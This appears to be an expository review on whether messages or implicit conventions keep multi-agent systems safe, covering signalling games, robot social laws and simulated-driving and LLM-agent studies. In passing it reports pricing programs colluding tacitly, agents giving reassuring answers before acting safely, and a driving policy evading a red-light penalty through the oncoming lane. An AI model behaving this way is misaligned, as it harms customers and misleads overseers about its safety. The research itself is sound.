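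Agents following a convention don't need to exchange messages, so there is no channel for an attacker to jam and no transmission delay. A robot using reciprocal avoidance still depends on its sensors, but a car that keeps right around a blind bend does not need to detect an oncoming car to avoid it.

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, give another reason to value conventions. They argue that people mostly apply their sense of appropriateness, or what one should do in a given setting, quickly and without deliberation. For example, two people hurrying across a campus can steer through a crowd while talking about something else. Many of the standards they follow, such as how close to stand to someone, have no agreed wording, so nobody could write them all down as rules.

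Leibo and colleagues' example for machines is a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside lost phones. Safety researchers in 2016 considered it hard to specify every such exception in a reward function. Leibo and colleagues reply that a language model has learned these exceptions from human text, so a designer can tell the robot to behave as a human janitor would. They also argue that societies hold together despite deep disagreements about values, through shared norms and institutions for settling conflicts. If this is also true of machines, agents could be safe together without having the same goals. However, their evidence comes mainly from people, and they acknowledge that users can trick a language model into abandoning its role.

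In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) make a related case for groups of language-model agents, arguing that explicit rules are precise but rigid, whereas norms cover more situations and can adapt through ordinary interaction, without renegotiation. To study how such norms form, they had 12 agents play 20 rounds of a game in groups of four. Each agent received 10 points per round and chose how many to put in a common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. Each point contributed returned only 0.4 to the agent that gave it but 1.6 to the group as a whole, so selfish agents would give nothing.

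In some runs, the researchers privately asked each agent after every round what others typically gave and what one ought to give, then included the answers in that agent's later prompts. This raised average contributions for all four models tested, by between 0.58 and 1.39 points. Letting the agents discuss their choices as well made them agree more closely about what was typical, but it did not significantly raise contributions for any model and lowered them for one. The models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B. The experiment supports the idea that expectations can sustain cooperation, but because the agents were prompted to think about expectations, it does not show that they would form them as readily without being asked.

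### Arbitrary, slow to change and hard to inspect

An arbitrary convention is mostly harmless when the alternatives are equally good, as with driving on the left or the right. But Leibo and colleagues distinguish arbitrariness from indifference, since a group can follow one convention even though all its members would prefer another, like the drivers stuck on the left in the numerical case above. Because the local convention is arbitrary, a newcomer also cannot work it out by reasoning and has to observe it or be told.

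Conventions change slowly because an agent that switches alone only causes mismatches. Supporters can answer that this also makes conventions dependable. Groups can still change a convention deliberately, for instance through a new law, and a large enough committed minority can sometimes overturn one. A company that controls every robot in a warehouse could switch them all overnight, while companies that share a road would have to agree on a date.

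The objection that conventions are difficult to inspect is harder to answer, because a convention may exist only in the agents' habits. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that agents may cooperate because they share expectations, hope for favourable treatment or imitate one another. Groups that cooperate for these different reasons can look identical until conditions change. Asking agents about their expectations helps, but when the researchers disrupted the groups, expectations recovered faster than behaviour, so agents may give reassuring answers before they act safely. If agents cannot answer questions, inspectors can only test their behaviour, and those tests may miss the rare situations that matter most.

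### Conventions that harm outsiders

A convention can serve those who follow it at the expense of everyone else. Leibo and colleagues note that people once considered slavery appropriate. With pricing programs, the main worry is *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to.

Suppose two shops each earn 10 a day while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 on the first day, but then its rival cuts its price too and both earn 4 a day from then on. Undercutting gains 8 once and loses 6 on every later day, so the undercutter is worse off overall by the third day. Each shop keeps its price high because it expects the other to do the same and to retaliate if undercut. Programs that set prices by trial and error could reach this arrangement without exchanging a message, and a regulator who read all their communications would find no evidence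 of it.

The shops' convention strictly falls outside Lewis's definition, because their situation is not a coordination problem. Sugden's broader account covers such conventions of reciprocity. His example is two academics who swap houses every summer, each keeping the other's house tidy because a mess would bring retaliation. The shops keep overcharging customers because of the same threat of retaliation.

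Messages can support collusion too, so banning conventions would not remove the problem. A regulator could instead change the payoffs. If the rival shop could change its price only once a week, an undercutter would gain 8 a day for seven days, or 56 in all. Cancelling that gain would then take more than nine days of low prices, so undercutting would be more tempting and the high price harder to sustain.

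## The case that messages and conventions depend on each other

A third view holds that it is partly a mistake to ask whether messages or conventions keep agents safe, because messages get their meaning from conventions and many conventions began as messages. Supporters of messages and supporters of conventions both assume that a designer can separate the two and compare them. But when either would have prevented a crash, there may be no fact about how much each contributed to safety.

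### Lanterns in the belfry

David Lewis also devised the standard model of how signals get their meaning. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a church sexton can see what the British soldiers are doing, but Paul Revere, who has to warn the countryside, can see only the church tower. The sexton hangs lanterns in the belfry to tell Revere what the soldiers are doing.

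The simplest version has two states, two signals and two acts. The soldiers come by land or by sea, with equal probability. The sexton sees which and hangs one lantern or two. Revere sees the lanterns and warns people of an attack by land or by sea. Both men earn 1 if the warning is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the sexton always uses different signals for the two states, and Revere always responds to them differently, each has two possible codes:

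| | Revere reads one lantern as "land" | Revere reads one lantern as "sea" |
|---|---|---|
| Sexton hangs one lantern for land | 1 | 0 |
| Sexton hangs one lantern for sea | 0 | 1 |

This table has the same structure as the one for two cars on a narrow road. There are two perfect codes with equal payoffs. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, points out that swapping the two signals in both men's strategies leaves every payoff unchanged, so only convention makes one lantern mean "land". Giving the drivers a radio therefore does not remove their coordination problem, because they now have to settle on the same code instead of the same side of the road. The radio still helps, because they can settle the code once and use it in many situations.

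If the two men come from parishes with different codes, every warning is wrong. Revere would be right half the time if he ignored the tower and guessed. The lanterns still carry full information, since anyone who knew the sexton's code could work out where the soldiers were. Retries and acknowledgements don't help here, because they protect against lost messages and every message arrives.

Noticing the error is not enough to fix it either. If both men switch codes after a wrong warning, they are mismatched again. If each tosses a coin after every wrong warning to decide whether to switch, they will have two wrong warnings on average before their codes match. A rule that only the receiver switches would limit them to one wrong warning, but that rule is another convention they would have to share.

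How far a receiver should trust a stranger's signal depends on how well the receiver could do without it. Suppose the soldiers come by land 90% of the time. Revere can be right 90% of the time by always warning of a land attack, so he should follow the lanterns only if he is more than 90% sure that he and the sexton share a code. The threshold is lower if missing an attack by sea would be much worse than missing one by land.

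Agents also need a convention for what it means when no message arrives. In Lewis's full example, no lantern means that the soldiers are staying in their barracks, so if the wind blows the lanterns out, Revere goes home even if the soldiers are coming. A lost message is safe at Dresner and Stone's intersection, because a car that receives no message has to stop at the line.

### Where the first code comes from

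If every message needs a convention, agents cannot have created their first convention by exchanging messages. Bertrand Russell found it hard to imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow. W. V. Quine used a similar argument to question whether language rests on convention. Lewis replied that a convention can grow out of precedent, without anyone agreeing to it.

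Skyrms describes how this could happen between two simple learners. The sender has an urn for each state, with balls of two colours, one for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls of two colours, one for each act. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal it stands for. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act it stands for. If the act is right, each learner returns the ball to its urn and adds another of the same colour. When the two states are equally likely, this process converges to one of the two perfect codes with probability 1.

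In harder games, populations don't always develop a reliable code. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, reports simulations of a game with three states, three signals and three acts, in which more successful strategies spread through a population. In 4.7% of runs, the population settled on a code that used one signal for two states, and receivers chose the right act only two-thirds of the time. Even with two states, if one is much more common, a population may never develop a code, because receivers do well enough by always choosing the act that suits the common state.

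The dispute continues for human language. *New Solutions, Old Problems* argues that Lewis never explained how someone could join a linguistic convention without already having a language. The problem is less pressing for machines, because their designers can agree on a code and give it to the agents before they meet.

### Agreeing first, then falling silent

Lewis's *Convention* (1969) treats agreement as one way to produce the shared expectations that coordination depends on, not as an alternative to them. One of Lewis's examples shows how agreement can turn into habit. Two people who have to meet every week make a new appointment each time. After a few weeks at the same place, one of them says "See you here next week". Later they both turn up without saying anything beforehand.

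In another example, four campers keep searching the same ground for firewood, so they agree that each will always search in a different direction from the others. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and one of them has been replaced by a new camper who never heard of it, but each still searches in his own direction. An observer arriving then would see an implicit convention and no trace of the conversation that began it.

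Conventions can also repair a broken channel. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, each would get a busy signal, and if both waited, nobody would ring. They could not discuss who should ring because the call had been cut off. Residents settled on a convention that the original caller would ring back. Newcomers learned this from experience or because someone told them, so messages also helped to spread the convention.

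### Traffic laws for robots

Engineers have deliberately used the same sequence of agreement and then silence. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers a building shared by many robots, each with its own programmer. Shoham and Tennenholtz had in mind a Stanford project that planned to put about 100 robots in one building. One programmer could not control them all, and if the robots negotiated whenever their paths crossed, they might have to negotiate at every step. The paper proposes *social laws*, restrictions on behaviour that every programmer obeys and expects the others to obey. In the terms used here, a social law is an agreed rule.

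The test case is a square grid with n rows and n columns, on which robots receive destinations at random times. Two robots collide if they are on the same square. The first law is for robots that cannot sense one another. Every robot moves one square at each step along a single fixed loop, which climbs the right-hand column and then snakes back down through the rest of the grid. Since they all move together, they never collide. But on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot sent to the square just behind it has to travel 9,999 steps.

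The second law gives robots more freedom, provided that they can see robots on neighbouring squares:

1. A coarse network of main roads covers the grid. Each road is one-way, and neighbouring parallel roads run in opposite directions.
2. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority.
3. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it leaves the main roads for the block that contains its destination.
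4. Inside a block, every robot enters at the same point and follows a set pattern of moves and waits that keeps it apart from the others.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that no collisions occur under this law. A journey that would take a robot t steps alone on the grid takes about t + 2n steps when the others are present, as long as the grid is large relative to the number of robots. A journey of n steps therefore takes up to about three times as long. On long journeys the robot uses almost no extra energy, because it can switch off its engine while it waits.

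The robots never send messages, but the designers had to work out in advance what the robots would otherwise have had to discuss. A simpler law, under which each robot gives way to any robot on its right, quickly leads to deadlock, as it does when four cars meet at a crossing. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that the general problem of finding a good law is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

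Someone also has to choose between laws that work equally well. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents at opposite corners of a two-by-two grid, each trying to reach the other's corner. A law that allows only clockwise moves or only anticlockwise moves would prevent collisions. But if each agent's programmer picked a law without telling the other programmer, the agents could collide, so the programmers need to communicate even though the agents don't.

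Fernandez and colleagues also give a way to compare laws. Let E be the reward an agent could expect under a law if no other agent interfered. The law is α-robust if every agent gets at least αE when all of them obey the law and plan as though they were alone. A speed limit of 10 miles per hour would make α high but E low. Suppose a strict law has α = 0.95 and E = 40, which guarantees an agent 38, while a looser one has α = 0.8 and E = 60, which guarantees 48. The looser law is better for that agent even though agents interfere with each other more often.

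All these guarantees assume that agents obey the social laws. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* objects that an agent might do better by breaking a law while the others obey it. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) calls relaxing this assumption an urgent problem.

Agents can also alternate between making explicit rules and acting without communicating. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) describes systems in which designated agents watch the others and generate new norms to resolve the conflicts they see. The boundary between explicit coordination and implicit convention is even less clear with language-model agents, since a designer can write a convention into their prompts.

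### Dividing the credit

Suppose that a group of agents has both a channel and a convention, and that someone wants to know how much each contributes to safety. In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of meetings that end in harm:

| | No convention | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 50 | 5 |
| Messages | 5 | 4 |

Whichever method the designer adds first, messages or the convention, removes 45 percentage points of harm, and the other then removes 1. Supporters of either method can therefore credit it with almost all of the reduction by putting it first. The same ambiguity arises whenever either method would be enough on its own, as with a deadlock that agents could break by talking or by following a priority rule.

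Game theorists have a standard way to divide credit in such cases. The Shapley value, which Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, traces to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley, averages each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could join. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here there are two orders, so messages receive

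½ × 45 + ½ × 1 = 23,

and the convention also receives 23. Together they account for the full reduction of 46 points.

This division is fair, but a designer cannot use it to predict what would happen if one method were missing. In a second invented case, the channel and the shared code are each useless without the other. Harm is 50% with neither or only one, and 5% with both. Whichever is added first removes no harm, and whichever is added second removes 45 points, so each is credited with the average, 22.5. These credits are almost the same as in the first case, but the situations are opposites, because removing the channel raises harm by 1 point in the first case and by 45 in the second.

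The shares also depend on how the analyst counts contributors. Suppose the convention in the first example consists of two rules, either of which has the convention's full effect alone. The credit for messages, averaged over the six possible orders of the three contributors, then falls from 23 to about 15.7, although the agents have not changed.

### Different ways to fail

Defenders of the distinction can accept this dependence and still argue that a live channel and a stored rule fail in different ways. A channel can lose a message, deliver it late or carry a false one. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) adds that agents acting for different people may send messages that are invalid in the current context, or exploit communication to steer an outcome towards their own goals. It calls for software that blocks such messages where possible and detects the rest as they arrive.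 A stored rule keeps working when the channel fails, but it can be out of date, fail to cover the case at hand, or differ from another agent's rule, which the agents may not discover until they collide.

The first invented example shows why this matters. Suppose the channel is down in 10% of meetings and the convention does not apply in another 10%, with the two failures independent of each other. With only one method, harm is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5%. With both, it is

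0.81 × 4 + 0.18 × 5 + 0.01 × 50 = 4.64%.

The second method now removes nearly 5 points of harm, compared with only 1 when both methods always worked. But if a single cause disables both at once, harm with both methods is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 50 = 8.6%, and the second method removes less than 1 point. Relying on a shared code could lead to such a joint failure. If the agents' priority rule and their messages both depend on the same meaning of "right", both will fail when a newcomer uses the word differently.

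## Simulated traffic with and without messages

In a driving simulator, researchers can switch off the channel between cars, run the same traffic again and count the extra crashes. The counts are easy to misread because a message can prevent a crash in two ways. It can report an approaching cyclist to a car that can't see past a parked lorry, or it can settle which of two cars in plain view of each other goes first.

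A message that settles which car goes first is coordination. A message reporting a cyclist the other car can't see makes up for a blocked view, as a well-placed camera would. The two kinds differ in whether a car that could see everything around it would still need the message. Such a car wouldn't need the report about the cyclist, but it might still need "you go first", because no camera can show a decision the other driver hasn't made yet.

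### Cars that learn their own signals

For a decade, researchers have tested learned messages on a small task called Traffic Junction. Cars enter a grid of crossing roads at random and follow fixed routes. At each step a car moves forward or brakes, and it sees only the squares around it. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus introduced the task in 2016 along with CommNet, a neural network in which each car sends a list of numbers and receives the average of the other cars' lists. The numbers have no preset meaning, and training adjusts them together with the driving. Cars with this channel crashed much less often than cars without it. Later systems also learned when to send messages and to whom, which reduced communication.

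Cars that learn to drive with messages can come to depend on them. In *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured near-perfect success in Traffic Junction with an unrestricted channel. Limiting the bandwidth lowered performance by roughly 10 to 30%, and an attack that corrupted the messages lowered it by about 60%. To avoid this dependence, the researchers use messages only during training. Each agent learns to use its own view to estimate the information it would have received in messages, and later acts without the channel. This can work only where the agent's view contains some clue to that information.

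The success rate in Traffic Junction doesn't show whether messages help by giving the sender's position or by announcing what it is about to do, such as brake. The cars are nearly blind, so either kind of message would help them.

### Seeing past an obstacle

*CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates sharing information from coordinating plans. It puts language-model drivers into six accident-prone scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic vehicle physics. In three scenes, something blocks a driver's view and another vehicle, sometimes a stationary truck with no destination, can describe what is there. In the other three, the drivers' plans conflict as they overtake, join a highway or leave it. Every half-second, each driver picks a command such as "slow down" and can send a message in English.

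The drivers practised each scene up to 60 times, which changed their notes but not the underlying model. Some reflected alone on their failures, while others stored corrected versions of their past actions and looked up similar cases later. Cui and colleagues tested both kinds of driver with and without the channel. A third group, which always had the channel, discussed its failures in debriefings. The table gives the percentage of cars that collided.

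| Scene | Reflection, silent | Reflection, talking | Corrections, silent | Corrections, talking | Debriefing, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked view: overtaking | 87.8 | 63.3 | 62.0 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Blocked view: red light | 94.4 | 37.8 | 93.3 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Blocked view: left turn | 76.7 | 51.1 | 64.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |
| Conflicting plans: overtaking | 32.8 | 55.6 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 3.3 |
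| Conflicting plans: joining a highway | 15.0 | 20.0 | 35.6 | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| Conflicting plans: leaving a highway | 32.8 | 53.9 | 33.9 | 49.4 | 18.3 |

Messages reduced collisions in every comparison where something blocked the drivers' view. When plans conflicted, drivers who had practised alone collided more often with messages than without them in five of six comparisons. Cui and colleagues suspect that badly chosen messages added noise. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the spread between runs was often 20 points or more, so individual figures are imprecise. The drivers also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may handle such conversations better.

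In *CoSel*, Li, Que and colleagues (2026) tested a car that receives reports from a roadside sensor unit rather than from another driver. The car's planner uses only its own cameras and proposes several paths and speeds. A separate program uses both the cameras and the roadside reports to predict how everyone nearby will move. It normally keeps the planner's choice unless the predicted collision risk exceeds 30%, and then switches to the closest alternative that passes the check.

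On 85 simulated routes, the planner alone had a driving score of 57.6 out of 100. The score starts from the share of the route completed and falls with each collision or other infraction. Checking the planner's choices against the car's own detections raised the score to 62.9, and adding the roadside reports raised it to 70.7. About two-fifths of the gain therefore came from the check against the car's own detections. Anyone who compared only the planner alone with the full system would wrongly attribute the whole gain to the messages.

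Li and colleagues then removed every pedestrian from the car's camera and laser scanner data in 72 staged scenes. The planner alone collided in 50 of them. The full system collided in 19, compared with 17 when its own sensors could detect the pedestrians. The pedestrians had not agreed to anything, so the messages were making up for missing sensor data.

Such rescues are rare in ordinary driving. In the simulated expert driving that Li and colleagues used for training, the car's own sensors could detect 97.7% of the 7,158 things that made the expert brake. In 303 episodes on the test routes, only the roadside unit reported the danger that made the planner's choice too risky. In 73% of these episodes, the car's own sensors confirmed the conflict within six seconds, typically 1.4 seconds later. At 50 km/h, a car travels 19 metres in that time, which can determine whether it stops in time to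 avoid a collision.

### Settling who goes first

Drivers who held debriefings did far better when their plans conflicted. After a run that failed through poor cooperation, one driver proposed a joint plan, the others commented in turn, and each wrote notes for later runs. Complicated messages had confused them, so they settled on short commands such as "hold" and "go", which can settle who goes first if the drivers already agree on what each command commits them to. When Cui and colleagues trained a small, fast model to copy the debriefed drivers, its messages averaged 28 to 59 bytes where plans conflicted and 223 to 298 bytes where something blocked the view.

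But the researchers never tested the debriefed drivers with the channel off. If drivers had agreed in a debriefing that the merging car waits, they could follow that rule without sending messages. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from messages during the runs and how much from discussion between them.

*CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares negotiation with a traffic rule. The researchers built 92 tasks in which two to eight cars have conflicting routes. The negotiating cars broadcast their planned paths, and those whose paths might cross form a group and take turns speaking. An evaluator then scores the group's plan for agreement, safety and efficiency and sends back criticism for the next round. The comparison cars follow a rule based on traffic norms. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each method completed with a perfect score.

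| | Traffic rule | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 72 | 72 |
| Merging into one lane | 90 | 92 |
| Changing lanes | 25 | 50 |
| All tasks | 72 | 80 |

Negotiation brought no improvement at intersections, where traffic rules specify priority most fully. Its advantage came mainly from lane changes, in which cars travelling side by side have to cross one another's paths. However, Liu and colleagues describe three of their methods as cooperative and appear to include the rule-based one. Those cars may therefore have shared data too, in which case the comparison is not between cars with and without communication.

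Negotiation could also do harm. The system completed 13% of tasks perfectly without negotiation, but none when every car negotiated with every other car instead of only with its own group, because the cars kept stopping and covered only about 10% of their routes. This version still had the best infraction score of all, 0.94 out of 1, because the cars moved too little to crash often, and a count of collisions alone would have ranked it as the safest design.

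A later benchmark, MDrive, found a much smaller advantage for negotiation. Li and colleagues reproduce its results for CoLMDriver and for a variant that follows rules instead of negotiating. On Liu and colleagues' own benchmark, negotiation succeeded in 76.9% of scenarios and rules in 75.1%. Averaged over three sets of scenarios, the figures were 68.1% and 67.3%, and rules did better on one set.

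CoSel cars follow a priority rule instead of bargaining. The car that expects to reach the crossing point first has priority, and an index number breaks ties. The other car treats the crossing point as an obstacle until the first has passed, much as in Dresner and Stone's reservation system but without a central manager. Of 175 cars in one set of scenarios, 21 hit another vehicle when the cars shared no messages, and 8 did when they shared them. The uncertainty is wide, from about 1 to 14 fewer crashes per 100 cars. Each message combined what the car had detected, where it planned to go and the data needed to work out priority, so some of the 13 avoided crashes may have been due to better detection. Li and colleagues also assumed that messages always arrive on time, which is important because the priority rule works only if both cars have the same data.

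### Road rules that emerge without talk

Simulated cars that are trained together for long enough can learn to share a road without exchanging messages. Cui and colleagues chose scenes that tend to cause crashes, so their collision rates can't be compared with rates from more ordinary simulated traffic. No study covered here tests the best drivers with messaging and the best drivers without it in the same scenes.

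*Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* describes how such practice can produce familiar rules. Each car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. If two cars collide, both lose the point, whoever was to blame. There are small penalties for delay and jerky control, and none for breaking a traffic rule. All the cars run the same neural network and sense their surroundings with a simulated laser scanner that reaches 50 metres. The researchers varied the number of cars and the share of laser readings that went missing.

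A car alone at a crossroads ignored the traffic light, because it had nothing to gain from stopping. The cars ran the light less often when there were more of them or when their sensors were worse. A car with a clear view can sometimes cross safely on red, but a car with a patchy view does better to wait until it can rely on cross traffic having stopped. The cars saw the light only as a number and had to learn which value meant stop. The code was therefore arbitrary, and the researchers worked out afterwards which value corresponded to red.

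Lanes emerged in a similar way. A few cars would circle the middle of the junction as if it were a roundabout, while eight cars kept to two lanes on the right-hand side of the road. Losing a quarter or half of the laser readings made the cars follow lanes more consistently, but losing three-quarters kept them from learning well. On a one-way highway, faster cars gathered on one side and slower cars on the other. The cars also slowed for pedestrians at crossings, and they kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for human drivers in recorded traffic.

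Right of way was less reliable. The car that reached the intersection first also left first only about 85% of the time, so the other cars still had to watch and brake.

Poor perception is therefore a reason for conventions as well as for messages. In one version of the experiment, each car could send a single bit to the car behind, like a turn signal. The cars relied on this bit more as their sensors got worse. It mostly indicated the sender's heading. A good laser scanner would have detected much of that anyway, so the bit, too, partly substituted for perception.

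In *Robust autonomy emerges from self-play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained drivers in a similar way on a far larger scale, using a system called Gigaflow. One policy controls all the moving traffic and learns without human driving data. The roads are variations on a few synthetic maps. The reward has nine terms, including penalties for collisions, discomfort and driving against the lane. The weights on these terms vary from driver to driver, so the traffic includes cautious and reckless cars. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) report in *TerraZero* that the simulator computes 530,000 agent steps per second on eight graphics processors.

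Gigaflow did well on tests it had not trained for. It scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes, and 93.8 on nuPlan's val14, a benchmark based on recorded urban scenes in which the other cars react. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) notes that Gigaflow also drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in a long simulation. Because that simulation used self-play, the benchmark scores are better evidence of how Gigaflow handles unfamiliar traffic.

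Wu and colleagues, at the driving-software company Applied Intuition, worried that a policy trained only against itself would learn habits that only its copies share. They added scripted cars with varied driving styles, crashed vehicles, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians. Their policy scored 94.2 on val14, slightly above Gigaflow, and 99.0 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with Gigaflow's 98.4.

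Wu and colleagues also report that their cars kept left on left-hand maps without being shown how. But the maps give the direction of every lane, and the reward penalises driving the wrong way. So these cars read an agreed rule from the map, whereas the cars in the 2020 experiment had to develop their own.

Wang and colleagues show that simulated cars can learn a city's driving conventions by practising on its maps. After Singapore-trained cars practised by self-play on maps of Boston, all four cars in the scene that had ended in a head-on crash kept right and reached their goals. Across the Boston tests, the share of episodes that failed with a collision fell from 11.2% to 2.6%. Boston-trained cars that practised by self-play on Boston maps still drove far worse in Singapore than cars that had practised on Singapore maps.

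### Adding half an hour of human driving

Drivers can't learn from a map how much room to leave or how quickly to take a gap. Those trained by self-play with a simple reward tend to drive very fast and thread through narrow spaces, which works among copies of themselves that expect it. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested how much human driving data it takes to correct this.

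They first trained a small network, the anchor, to imitate human drivers. Then they trained a second policy by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the anchor:

training loss = self-play loss + λ × average divergence of the policy from the anchor.

The self-play loss depends on whether a car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road. The divergence measures how much the two networks' action probabilities differ in the situations the policy encounters, and λ sets the weight of this term. As in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, human examples steer the policy towards one way of driving, and it learns the rest through self-play. The self-play amounted to about 63 years of driving, and all training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

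To test the result, the researchers placed the policy's car in recorded traffic, where the other road users retraced their original paths. The table gives percentages from 10,000 scenes that the policy had not trained on. In the last column, copies of the policy drive all the cars.

| Human driving used | Collisions with recorded traffic | Of these, at fault | Left the road | Collisions among copies |
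|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 minutes | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 hours | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 30 hours | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data as an anchor cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data barely reduced them further. The remaining at-fault collisions were also milder, with 2.0% changing a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for the policy without human data. An imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving had a higher at-fault collision rate than the anchored policy, at 1.6%.

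The anchor reduced collisions, but cars with it left the road more than twice as often, so the share of trips that reached the goal without either kind of accident barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%. These cars also drove more slowly, finishing in 6.4 seconds on average instead of 3.8. Some of the drop in collisions may come from caution, which would help a car among drivers with almost any convention. In the 200 hardest scenes, 2.1 to 2.8% of trips still ended in an at-fault collision.

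An anchor may also help policies from separate training runs work together. That may be why Wang and colleagues' five adapted policies drove well together, so their result provides little evidence about cars from companies that start from different models of human driving.

### Traffic that cannot react

A recorded driver follows the same path whatever the new car does. Suppose that, in the recording, a driver stopped before a narrow bridge, let one car through and set off at the sixth second. If the new car reaches the bridge a second later than the original did, the recorded driver will set off anyway and hit it, whereas a live driver would look first. Recorded cars can also run into the back of a car that is driving sensibly, so Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately.

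Recorded traffic also hides failures because the recorded drivers can't react to the new car. The test can't show whether people would give way to a car that pushes in, whether they would resent it, or whether they would understand a car that creeps forward to claim its turn. Two polite drivers can't get stuck waiting for each other either, because the recorded one will move at its recorded time. Recorded traffic therefore tests whether a car can fit around what people did, but not how people would adjust to the car, which is the other half of a convention.

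Policies trained in recorded traffic can also learn to rely on that traffic never responding to them, as some of those trained by Cornelisse and colleagues did. These policies had at-fault collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes with recorded traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2% of scenes when they drove among copies of themselves.

Many simulators offer cars that react to other traffic, using a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model. These cars keep a safe gap behind the vehicle ahead and otherwise follow the middle of their lane. They can brake for a car that enters their lane but can't negotiate with it. Wang and colleagues point out a similar limitation in the standard realism score, which compares movements such as speed and spacing but doesn't directly assess signals, horns or courteous gestures.

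### Relying on others to give way

Failures that recorded traffic hides are easier to see in staged encounters. Sisask and colleagues trained policies by self-play on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy one. They staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither slowed. None ended in a crash, but in 59% the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one case.

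This habit works perfectly among copies. On a real road, a car that has learned it might pull out of a side street, relying on the traffic on the main road to brake.

In CARLA, where other programs drove the surrounding traffic, the policies sometimes pulled out to pass and met an oncoming car, and both cars braked and deadlocked. The policies got stuck in 17% of the CARLA scenes, either for this reason or because they stopped in the middle of a tight turn. In another benchmark, 11% of the failures that Sisask and colleagues examined happened when the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. They concluded that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating. Robots that each make half the turn have the same weakness when a partner does not turn.

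Varied training partners did not remove the problem. Following Gigaflow, Sisask and colleagues gave each driver its own penalty for collisions, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Drivers with a penalty below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a driver. The other driver's caution made little difference. The researchers suggest that avoiding a crash is a joint effort and that one driver has a limited ability to prevent it alone.

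The Tartu policies scored 17 to 30 on the CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 92 to 99, and Gigaflow rarely broke the rules on stop signs and red lights. Scale or a better reward may therefore prevent some of these failures. The treatment of lights in training may matter too. In the Tartu simulation, each light started in a random state and changed at random times, so a driver with a green light could not infer whether cross traffic had a red one. The cars had no reason to obey the lights except the penalty for running them. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers reviewed, the car avoided that penalty by swinging through the oncoming lane, where it did not apply.

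The policy was also inconsistent with pedestrians, stopping for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. These pedestrians walked along fixed paths, so the test can't measure how many people would have stepped back.

Sisask and colleagues propose extra penalties for some of these faults. They have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded at a stop line, so they suggest learning that from human driving, as Cornelisse and colleagues do. Half an hour of recordings contains only 200 nine-second clips, and few of them may show a car yielding at a stop line.

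## Language-model agents sharing resources and code

LLM agents, which use a large language model to choose their actions, can communicate in plain English from the start, whereas simulated cars had to learn their signals or get them from a designer. Researchers have compared LLM agents with and without messaging in a puzzle about shared forks, in software projects and in a simulated fishery. Messaging helped most when agents could exchange several rounds of messages before acting, and least when they couldn't see what the others were doing.

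### Five philosophers and five forks

The dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965, is the standard illustration of deadlock. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the fork on the left, each philosopher must wait for the neighbour on the right to put one down. The same circular waiting occurs when four cars at a crossing each give way to the car on the right.

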